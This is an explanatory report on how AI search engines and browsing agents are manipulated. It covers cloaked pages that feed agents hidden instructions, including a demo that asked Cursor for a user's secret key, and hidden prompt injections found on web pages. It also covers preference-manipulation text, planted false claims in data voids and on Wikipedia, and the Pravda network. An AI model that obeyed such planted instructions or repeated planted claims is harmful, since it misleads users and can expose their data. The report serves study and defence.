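Finding poisoned images after downloading them is difficult too. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of images that attackers had altered slightly without changing the labels. Their method compares each image with a few that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. On a small standard dataset, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the data. It needs some confirmed poisoned images, which a developer facing a new attack may not have.

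### Pages that show AI agents something else

Search spammers use cloaking to show a crawler a respectable page while people see the scam. An attacker can also use cloaking to manipulate AI agents that browse the web, by showing people and search crawlers the respectable page and sending only the agent false information or hidden instructions. The 200 cloaked pages in Chen and colleagues' tests of AI search engines were the older kind, meant to fool a search crawler.

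Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated the newer kind of cloaking, which targets AI agents, on an internal test site with software documentation. People saw the normal documentation, while the coding agent Cursor got a page that requested a secret key from the user's computer. The attack worked with each of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Zychlinski, who works for the software company JFrog, tried only one scenario and doesn't report the number of attempts, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

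Agents are often easy to recognise. Some companies publish how their agents identify themselves, which lets honest sites decide whether to admit them but also helps an attacker pick them out. Hiding an agent's name and address would not be enough to disguise it. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and a group of people book flights, shop and use a forum on a test site. Browser details often failed to separate one agent from another, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from each other and from people. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while the commercial system from Cloudflare, a web security company, detected one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also uses the timing of an agent's traffic and the way it sets up connections to identify it. It notes that some sites already serve misleading content to bots they detect.

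Zychlinski called for a large survey of cloaking against agents. The closest evidence is a count of web page instructions aimed at AI systems, most of which were hidden from human readers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions and checked the matches, partly by hand. They found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions, and fewer than 2% came from comments and other user posts.

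The researchers found about 3,300 more through two services that scan the internet for servers. About 70% of the combined total were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Many of the instructions were defensive. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to expose AI bots, while 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, small models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

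These figures leave out hidden text, such as a false claim about a product, that does not contain a typical phrase. They also leave out anything a site shows to an AI agent but not to Common Crawl's crawler. Much of the hidden text would probably not get into a training corpus, because text extraction drops headers and metadata. Ordinary text that a site hides through styling may be more likely to survive, since many extraction tools never display the page.

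### Does comparing fetches still work?

Comparing two copies of a page can reveal cloaking aimed at an AI agent if one visit looks like the agent and the other looks like a person. The agent's developer already has the first copy and can get the second with an ordinary browser on a home or mobile connection. Outside researchers cannot use the agent's IP address, but they can ask the agent to open a page and report what it received, much as Wang, Savage and Voelker used Google Translate. This report is less reliable than a downloaded copy because instructions hidden in the page might change what the agent says.

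An attacker could respond by sending everyone the same page at first, then changing it for visitors who scroll or type like an agent. To detect this, the second visitor would have to use the page as a person would. Repeating a visit is also impractical if the agent has logged in or is buying something. Zychlinski suggests varying an agent's browser details so that sites cannot easily recognise it, but this would also make it harder for honest sites to control which agents they admit.

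Comparing copies of a page also misses hidden text that a site sends to everyone, because all the copies contain it. A developer can filter out this text by displaying the page in a browser and removing whatever a person could not see. This takes more computing than reading the page's code but needs only one visit.

The resources needed for comparison depend on how many pages need checking. The 1.2 billion pages that Khodayari and colleagues examined took up about 200 tebibytes uncompressed and without images, or roughly 180 kilobytes each.

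| Method | Fetches per page | Data per page |
|---|---|---|
| Single crawl | 1 | 180 KB |
| One crawler copy and one browser copy | 2 | 360 KB |
| Two copies of every page, and all 33 for the tenth that differ | about 5 | 900 KB |
| All 33 fetches for every page | 33 | 6 MB |

The third row assumes that nine in ten pages would pass the first comparison, as they did for Dagger. The real figures would be higher, because a full browser also downloads images and scripts.

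An agent that reads ten pages to answer a question would need ten more fetches, or about 2 megabytes of text and code, to get a second copy of each. That is manageable, although the user may wait a little longer. A crawl of a billion pages would need another billion visits, which site owners also have to pay for. The checker would also need a steady supply of home and mobile IP addresses, because cloakers can add any address it uses too often to their lists.

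## A thousand search-spam pages tested on AI search engines

Pages that use old spam tactics to rank on Google rarely appear in AI-written answers. Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 of them on nine AI search engines and calculated that the engines kept out 99.78%. This is the most direct test so far of whether search spam also works on AI search engines, but the figure probably overstates how well they detect spam.

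### How the researchers chose the pages

They started with 11,800 search terms. About 2,500 came from earlier studies and concerned illegal goods or services, and the other 9,300 were trending searches. The researchers collected Google's top 50 results for each term and ran detectors for five spam tactics:

- semantic confusion, which mixes copied, legitimate text with an advert for something illicit
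- redirection, which exploits a weakness in a reputable site to send its visitors elsewhere
- cloaking
- keyword stuffing with trending search terms
- link farms.

The detectors found 1,602 pairs of a search term and a spam page, and the researchers kept 200 pairs for each tactic in a collection they call SEO-Bench. It probably contains some mislabelled pages. When the researchers checked 100 flagged pages for each tactic by hand, 99 of the redirection pages had been flagged correctly, but only 77 of the semantic confusion pages had.

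They then entered every search term three times in each engine. An attack succeeded if the answer linked to the spam page.

### Where the engines stopped the spam

On average, the engines did not search the web for 15.7% of the queries. When they did search, they did not retrieve the spam page 98.2% of the time. When they retrieved it, the model did not link to it in the answer 85.2% of the time. Multiplying the shares that got through gives 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 = 0.0022, so about 0.22% of attempts succeeded.

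This calculation combines averages from engines that behaved very differently. The last column below shows the result for each engine based on its own rates.

| Engine | Did not search | Did not retrieve the page | Retrieved it but left it out | Spam pages cited, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.8% | not visible | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini | 16.3% | not visible | 99.8% | about 2 |
| Perplexity | 4.6% | 98.2% | 64.7% | about 6 |
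| Komo | 4.2% | 94.9% | 67.3% | about 16 |
| Open WebUI | 8.1% | 96.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Khoj | 30.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 0 |
| Storm | 0% | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 1 |
| Perplexica | 0% | 100% | – | 0 |
| GPT Researcher | 1.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 0 |

For ChatGPT and Gemini, the fourth column covers both later stages, because the researchers could not see which pages those engines retrieved. The nine engines cited spam pages in about 25 of 9,000 combinations of page and engine, or 0.3%, so the averaging made little difference to the total. Komo accounted for more than half of the 25 citations, and about nine of the pages it cited used semantic confusion. Keyword stuffing failed on every engine.

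Some of the filtering in the last stage probably comes from the models' safety training rather than an ability to spot spam. When the researchers searched for illegal goods and services, illicit sites made up 11% of the pages Open WebUI retrieved but only 0.2% of the pages its answers linked to. Safety training would not filter out a misleading page about a legal product.

### Why rewriting the question helps

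Many spam pages target an exact phrase. Few legitimate pages contain an odd phrase like "cheap luxury handbag outlet free delivery", so a page that repeats it can rank well for people who type it. An AI search engine may rewrite that query as "affordable designer handbags". The spam page then loses its exact match and has to compete with established shops and magazines. The spammer cannot see the new query, which also differs between engines. GPT Researcher lengthened 78% of queries, while the other engines that disclosed their rewrites shortened queries more often.

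Chen and colleagues tested this by sending the rewritten queries to Google, and 98.16% no longer brought up the spam page. The more the wording changed, the less often the page appeared. It came up for 1.6% of queries with roughly 20 to 50% of their characters changed, and for 0.5% of those with larger changes.

Even when less than about a tenth of the characters in the query had changed, the page appeared only 9.5% of the time. The edits may not explain the whole drop, because spam pages often disappear from results within days and the researchers reported all 1,602 of theirs to Google. They give no figures for rerunning the original queries alongside the rewritten ones, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the rewriting.

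### Problems with the 99.78% figure

SEO-Bench selected pages that had succeeded on Google, so an engine with a different index could fail to return them without recognising them as spam. The standard for success on Google was also low, since even a page in 40th place counted. Few people would scroll that far, and an AI search engine might not read that far either.

Different engines often cite different pages even when no spam is involved. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared the links that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity gave for the same commercial questions on one day in June 2026. On average, two engines shared less than 1% of their combined links, and in 85% of comparisons they shared none. The study used only 15 questions, all about one kind of software, and its author works for a company that monitors AI citations. But Tannenbaum also cites a study by Grossman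 and colleagues that covered 11,500 queries. In that study, the sources used by Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped by less than 20% on average.

An honest page from Google's top 50 might therefore have appeared in few AI answers too. Chen and colleagues did not run the same test on honest pages from those results, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 98.2% blocked at retrieval was due to spam filtering and how much to ordinary differences between search systems.

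ChatGPT cited none of the spam pages when it searched, but it did not search at all for 75.8% of the queries. It refused 30.6% of those queries for safety reasons and misread the other 69.4% as statements, which amounts to about 53% of all queries (0.758 × 0.694). The search terms were short keywords, but people often ask assistants full questions, which would probably trigger a search more often.

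The researchers also used older models, both from 2024: GPT-4o mini for ChatGPT and the open-source engines, and Gemini 1.5 for Gemini. Newer models may recognise spam better, but they may also search more often and so come across more of it.

### Seven newer tactics on 450 test sites

Chen and colleagues also looked for tactics that might work better on AI search engines. They compared pages that ranked higher in these engines than on Google with pages that ranked lower. The pages that ranked higher split their text into more, shorter pieces and had more images and other media, as well as more internal links.

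The researchers designed seven tactics, partly from these findings, and built 50 small websites for each. They added 50 plain sites and 50 that used semantic confusion. Each of the 450 sites promoted a different brand of the same product. The researchers asked each engine for recommendations ten times. ChatGPT and Gemini would not open the sites, which left seven engines.

The two most successful tactics were splitting the text into shorter segments and adding text that matched the queries an engine was likely to generate. For each engine, the table shows the share of retrieved test sites that used each approach. If all nine types of site had done equally well, each would have a share of 11%.

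| Engine | Plain sites | Text matching likely rewritten queries | Short text segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| Komo | 8% | 24% | 30% |
| Open WebUI | 9% | 27% | 29% |
| Khoj | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| Storm | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexica | 20% | 8% | 46% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 22% | 65% |

These percentages are shares of the successes. The 65% for GPT Researcher means that about two thirds of the test sites it retrieved had short segments, but it does not show how often such a site would succeed. The prompts also told the engines to search only the test domain, so the sites competed only with each other. Some of the percentages are based on small counts. Perplexity's shares of the sites cited in its answers are all multiples of 12.5%, which would fit a total of eight citations.

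The experiment suggests that rewriting the question is an incomplete defence. A language model can guess how another model will rewrite a question, and pages written for those guesses did better than plain ones on most of the engines.

### How much does GEO rewriting gain?

Shorter paragraphs are not deceptive, and many honest site owners make changes like this to appear in AI answers. The term generative engine optimization comes from a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which reported that rewriting could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and rewrote one of them. They measured visibility by how much of the answer drew on that page, giving more weight to text near the beginning of the answer.

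| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% |
| Added references to sources | 24.6% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%. The model always received the rewritten page, so the experiment did not test whether a search engine would still find it. The method also did not strictly check that the added statistics and references were true. Keyword stuffing made results slightly worse, which is consistent with its failure in SEO-Bench.

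*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results. The team tested nine ways of rewriting pages in six areas, including shopping, news and general web questions, and measured whether the model cited the page earlier. Only three of the 54 combinations gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best rewrite, which put a summary at the top of the page, moved retail products up an average of 0.36 places. Moving the original page to the top of the list the model received raised it by 2.77 places. Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2024 results to the different measures used, because a model can write more about a page without citing it earlier.

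The gains shrink further when competing pages use the same method. As Puerto and colleagues increased the number of pages using it from one to all ten, the average benefit fell towards zero, because one page can move up the list only if another moves down.

Both studies gave the model a fixed set of pages. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process, with 2,700 queries and about 171,000 web pages. The system retrieved pages by matching words, reranked them and passed the best ten to GPT-5 mini. The ten methods tested for rewriting a page's main text made the system, on average, 9% less likely to retrieve the page in its top 20 and 6% less likely to cite it. Some rewrites replaced common words with rare ones, such as "somnolence" for "sleeping", so the pages no longer matched what people searched for. Rewriting only the title, description, headings and structured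 data increased retrieval by 22% but citations by just 2%.

The results for AutoGEO, one of the ten methods, depended heavily on the test setting. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, reported an average visibility gain of 36% when the model received five pages directly. In the full process, AutoGEO's rewrites of the main text cut retrieval by 36% and citations by 22%. The loss at retrieval was only 2% when Kim and colleagues used a retriever that compares meanings instead of words. Real search engines combine many signals, so the true effect could lie anywhere between these results.

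The studies also differ in how much of a page they let a method change. Wen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) that one method may only add a short passage while another may rewrite the whole page, so a higher score can come from more freedom to edit rather than a better technique. Martinez found no technique in the 45 studies that had been shown to make pages easier to find across engines and over time.

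People optimise their pages anyway. The detector in *GEO-Flag* (2026) found signs of GEO on 8.9% of the pages analysed from Google Search and Gemini results, and on 16.4% of those that listed a 2026 modification date. These are one detector's estimates and do not show whether the pages were deceptive or whether the changes worked.

### Pushing a model to prefer one product

Deliberate manipulation has produced much larger effects than ordinary rewriting. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) introduced the term "preference manipulation" for text that makes a model favour the writer's product over competing products. The text can be an instruction to the model, often hidden from human readers, or an exaggerated claim.

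The researchers created web pages for fictional cameras and asked Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. It recommended the fictional camera 34.0% of the time without manipulation and 59.4% with it, slightly more often than the real ones (57.9%). The prompts named the researchers' own domain because their pages would not have ranked in an ordinary search. In a separate test that did not name the domain, they placed a hidden instruction on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well for the laboratory's name, and it influenced Bing Copilot, GPT-4o and Perplexity. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so the Bing figures do not describe the current product.

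When four products competed, each seller usually gained by manipulating the model, whatever the others did. But if all four did it, the engine recommended every product less often than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several pages contained text meant to manipulate it. Puerto and colleagues studied honest rewriting, where the gains only cancelled out.

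Later experiments found that newer models were still vulnerable. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 lists of ten products from Amazon searches and added text to the last product on each list. The models never ranked that product first without the added text, but they ranked it first 80.3% of the time on average with the most effective kind of text.

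*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) used real web pages and two more recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers saved the pages each model had found for a recommendation query, then had an automated attacker edit the copy of one page up to 20 times, with feedback after each attempt. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The successful edits worked about 80% of the time when reused in new sessions. The trials covered only eight combinations of query and model.

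In both experiments the model always received the altered text, so neither tested whether a live search would retrieve it. A spammer with a new website would still need to get it retrieved, which rarely happened with the SEO-Bench pages. This is easier for a business that edits a page the engine already uses, although the edits could affect the page's ranking.

The edits that worked best for Caville and colleagues were generally ready-made lists and plain statements about rankings, not instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss them. Nestaas and colleagues give a similar example of a shop that says it sells the best and cheapest smartphones. Ordinary SEO encourages site owners to match their pages to what people search for, so the wording alone is not a sign of manipulation. An engine would have to check whether the claim is true.

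## False claims on topics with few sources

A claim is hardest to check when only one web page discusses it, because a search engine or AI assistant has nothing to compare the page with. Anyone who wants to plant a false claim can pick a topic nobody else has written about. Pranksters were already exploiting this lack of sources in the early 2000s.

### The "miserable failure" prank

In a Google bomb, people make someone else's page rank for an odd or insulting phrase by linking to it with that phrase as the clickable text. The "miserable failure" prank on George W. Bush began in late October 2003, when the blogger George Johnston asked others to link those words to Bush's biography on the White House website. According to Snopes' *Miserable Failure* (2003), the biography was Google's second result for the phrase by the last week of November and its first soon afterwards, although the phrase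 appeared nowhere on the page. Craig Silverstein, Google's director of technology, saw nothing wrong with this, because the prank displaced no clearly legitimate site for "miserable failure".

Google (2007) also attributed the pranks to a lack of competition. They rarely worked for common searches, which have plenty of relevant pages. Google knew of fewer than a hundred well-known cases and had not treated them as urgent, but people had started to mistake the results for the company's own opinion. Its engineers did not want to edit the results of individual searches by hand, so they wrote an algorithm that analysed links and weakened many Google bombs. Searching for a phrase used in one of the pranks then usually returned articles about the prank.

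The fix did not always hold. Cutts explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* (2009) that Google reduced the effect of known Google bombs all the time but looked for new ones only occasionally, five or six times in 2008, because detection meant processing the whole index. Barack Obama's White House page inherited the old links to Bush's and ranked for "failure" until Google ran the detection again.

The new results also depended on journalists and bloggers having written about the prank. If nobody had noticed a Google bomb, there would have been no articles about it to show instead.

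### Why ranking needs a good page

A data void is a search topic on which so little has been written that a few pages can supply the whole answer. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, Texas, which has about 500 residents. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results, but most of those on the first page came from services that automatically generate a page for every American town. Someone with a new website and a little search engine optimization could easily have reached the first page too. Fewer than 3% of Bing searches went past the first page, so a place there was enough to reach most searchers.

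Ranking cannot solve this problem because it only puts the available pages in order. Suppose a search engine scores pages from 0 to 1 and gives a false page 0.2. In a search for "basketball", thousands of better pages rank above it. If it is the only page that matches a search, it comes first with the same score. Hiding every page below 0.5 would also hide many honest pages about small towns and obscure hobbies, which often score low because they have few links. Rewriting the question kept many spam pages out of AI answers in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it does not help if every version leads to the same page.

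Some data voids last only a few hours. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit quickly linked the town and the gunman's name with "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascists, and their claim reached the first page of results. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut off the attribution, so the headline read as a statement of fact.

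Other voids form around phrases that only one group uses. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalization began with a search for a phrase about race and crime. Hardly anyone except white supremacists used that phrase on websites. News coverage of the murders added other pages to the results, and white nationalists moved on to a new phrase.

### The hot-dog test

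In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether AI assistants would repeat a claim that existed only on his personal website. He spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. It cited a made-up championship in South Dakota. He put himself first, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to take part.

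Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes Germain's original report. Less than 24 hours after Germain published the article, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the ranking when he asked about it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers included a caveat that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

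The assistants found the false claim by searching the web, which Futurism says they did because their training data had nothing on the subject. Despite the title of Schneier's post, the claim did not get into the answers through training, which takes far longer than a day. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's data showed no interest in the topic, so Germain had little competition.

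The answers changed after other people wrote about the test. On the day of Schneier's post, a reader reported that xAI's chatbot Grok now described the article as deliberately fake. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page with herself in first place, but the chatbot still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his BBC report and several blog posts had strengthened his claim in search, even though the BBC report said the claim was untrue.

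Germain had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview presented two as real. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the BBC found similar tactics in answers about medical supplements and retirement finances. In May, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI responses.

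### A championship with two sources

In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes a similar experiment with the card game 6 Nimmt!, which as far as he knew had no world championship. He set up a website with a press release announcing that he had won the title in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about it to the game's Wikipedia article, citing his own site. The domain cost about $12 and the work took about 20 minutes. When he asked several chatbots who the champion was, more than one named him.

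The Wikipedia paragraph made the claim look better supported than Germain's, because a reader would find two sources that agreed, although both came from Stoner. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism quickly, but this paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until minutes after Stoner published his account in 2026. An unfamiliar claim on a page that gets little attention may be much less likely to be corrected than obvious vandalism.

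### One altered page among ten

Both experiments showed that the method can work, but not how often. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured this for product recommendations. They chose 225 real products in 15 categories and saved ten pages from a live web search for each. They then replaced the main brand on some pages with an invented one, changing nothing else. Twelve models read the pages and recommended products, and the attack counted as successful if the invented brand appeared in the answer. The models never recommended an invented brand in 275 trials with unaltered pages.

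When Luo and Chen altered the top three pages, the success rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most vulnerable model, and averaged 42.7%. Altering only the top page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time. The same page ranked anywhere from second to tenth worked only 1 to 4% of the time. An attacker therefore needs to control either the top result or several others. In this sample, more than half of the top results were on sites where anyone with an account can post.

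The 27% figure may be too low for many subjects. Luo and Chen tested single pages only on six models that anyone can download and in three categories (phones and computers, home appliances, and electronic accessories). In the test with three altered pages, the models were hardest to fool in these categories.

| Category | Average success with three altered pages |
|---|---|
| Restaurants | 81.7% |
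| Personal services | 60.6% |
| Dietary supplements | 60.0% |
| Skincare | 56.7% |
| Electronic accessories | 30.6% |
| Home appliances | 30.0% |
| Phones and computers | 22.8% |

The researchers suspected that models resist better when they already know the real brands. They asked six models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and measured each pair's agreement as the number of brands both named divided by the number either named. The attack tended to succeed less in categories where the models agreed more (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories). A model's own knowledge can therefore have gaps even on topics with plenty of web pages, such as restaurants.

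More reasoning raised the attack's success rate in the two models that Luo and Chen tested both with and without it, by 18 percentage points in one and 9 in the other. Some answers also included made-up support for the false brand, such as praise from an online community that none of the pages mentioned.

The experiment placed the altered pages directly in the results, so it does not show how hard it would be to get them there. An English version with three categories produced rates similar to those in the Chinese original, and eight of the twelve models were within 10 percentage points of their earlier rate.

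### The Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether a government is already using this weakness. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites, run from Moscow, that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024.

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, argues that the Pravda network is meant to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network's articles could reach a model through training data or live search, a strategy critics call LLM grooming. Wikipedia could help the articles reach models by either route. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors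 had steadily cited Pravda sites, which may let material from sanctioned Russian outlets back in under another name.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported an audit of ten chatbots that expanded on its findings from the year before. The chatbots repeated false claims from the Russian network in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

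The evidence of intent is better for a different Russian operation. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), they contain plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. One plan for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages. The agency created at least three sites resembling Wikipedia before a hosting company blocked them. The documents show that some Russian propagandists want to reach chatbots, but not that the Pravda network has succeeded in doing so.

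### How the choice of questions changes the result

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

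The citations came entirely from questions about obscure claims.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that major media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

*References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study, shows that even one of NewsGuard's questions, about whether Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, produced no Pravda links. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites because they find little else, and that the evidence for grooming is weak. They argue that if the network were targeting data voids, it would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the story.

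This argument does not rule out deliberate manipulation. A network that republishes everything will sometimes have the only English page on a subject without looking for gaps. A deliberate flood of articles would also have the most effect on subjects with no competing pages, which would produce the pattern in the table. An article in Riddle, a site about Russian politics, likewise argues that the two studies are compatible, because propaganda works best on obscure topics.

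NewsGuard asked about narrower claims, which explains part of the gap between 5% and 33.5%, but not all of it. Even if all 21 false answers had been replies to NewsGuard's questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13%. Alyukov and colleagues used only some of NewsGuard's questions, and the two teams may have judged answers differently. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much each difference contributed. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeated claims with answers that flagged them, although the published breakdown lists these separately.

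Later audits produced an even wider range of results:

- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and about 70% of them repeated the claims.
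- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about the Latvian parliamentary election from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones.

These percentages measure different things. An answer can cite a propaganda site to correct it, and a contested claim is not always false. None of them estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter Russian disinformation, because the researchers chose questions likely to bring it up. The Latvian study suggests that a topic well covered in one language may still be close to a data void in another.

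### Training or live search?

The simplest way to separate the two routes would be to ask the same questions with web search switched off. If a chatbot still repeated a false claim, it would probably have learned it in training. The researchers would also have to ask about similar claims that nobody had published, because a model may guess or agree with the question. Luo and Chen ran a check of this kind and found that, without any pages to read, the models named the invented brands in only 5 of 1,680 answers.

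Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search (*Additional methodological details*, 2025), so their results cannot show whether false claims came from training data or from search. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that Pravda articles end up in training data, but a count of false answers cannot show this if the chatbots could also search.

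Researchers can also use timing to tell whether a false claim came from training or search. A claim published after a developer collected a model's training data can reach an answer only through search. If a false claim has disappeared from the web and a model repeats it without searching, training is the likely source. Stoner's championship would be a good test case, because it stayed on Wikipedia long enough to enter the copies that developers train on. With an open corpus, researchers could also train two small models, one with the Pravda articles and one without.

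The evidence so far suggests that chatbots pick up these claims mainly through search. When a chatbot gives a working link to a Pravda page, that suggests it found the page online. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also attribute the differences they found mainly to how assistants retrieve pages, because citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the election. Training on the network's articles may also have an effect. The network publishes far more than the 250 documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has measured how many of its articles get through developers' filters or change what a model says.

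### Declining, warning and filling the gap

An assistant could have avoided the hot-dog mistake by saying it found no reliable source. To do this for other questions, it would have to recognise when the evidence is thin, and counting pages is not enough, as Stoner's two sources show. It would also have to decline many questions that a single page answers correctly, such as when a village museum opens.

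Luo and Chen's tests of defences show how serious this drawback can be. One filter allowed only brands that the same model would have recommended without reading any pages, so the pages could not add any new brands to its recommendations.

| Defence | Effect on false recommendations | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to distrust unfamiliar brands | success rate rose by 10.5 points | – |
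| Allowing only brands the model already knew | 95% removed | 68% |
| Allowing only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | 90% removed | 63% |
| Moving pages from edited sites to the top | 17% removed | none |

The instruction to be sceptical backfired most on the six commercial models, where the attack's success rate rose by an average of 24 points. Luo and Chen think the instruction made the models consider an invented brand that they would otherwise have ignored. Comparing sources works better if an attacker controls only a few of them, but it also removes many small brands.

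A warning keeps the answer available and tells the user how little evidence supports it. Alyukov and colleagues note that search engines already show banners for some data voids, though inconsistently, and suggest passing these warnings on to chatbots. The wording matters because a vague warning can make an invented story seem as credible as a denial. Of the 30 answers in their study that cited Pravda sites without supporting the false claim, about a third did this by referring to "conflicting reports". A more useful warning would state that all the reports come from one network, or that the only source is the personal website of the man who claims the title.

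Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages is not enough, because new ones can take their place unless someone publishes something better. Publishing something better worked against "miserable failure" and, at least with Grok, against the hot-dog claim. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organizations to fill gaps in advance. But an editor has to know which false claim to expect, and a debunking article can spread the claim further, as the headline about Sutherland Springs did.

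GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites run by hostile states, which assistants would exclude from their sources. This could keep the known Pravda domains out of answers even on topics with no good page. It would not have stopped Germain or Stoner, whose websites were not part of any known network.

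## Planted posts on Reddit and paid accounts on Chinese platforms

A list of known bad sites cannot keep out a false claim on Reddit or Wikipedia, because assistants have good reason to use both. Spammers learned long ago that a page ranks better on a site that search engines already trust. Two studies from 2026 examine this tactic against AI assistants. One simulated planted comments, and the other traced a commercial network of accounts on Chinese platforms.

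### Renting a site's reputation

Google ranks a page partly by the reputation of the whole site it is on. Google's *Annex 1* (2026), a submission to the UK competition authority, explains that a new page on a generally good site is probably good too. All else being equal, the same text therefore ranks higher on a well-regarded site than on an unknown one.

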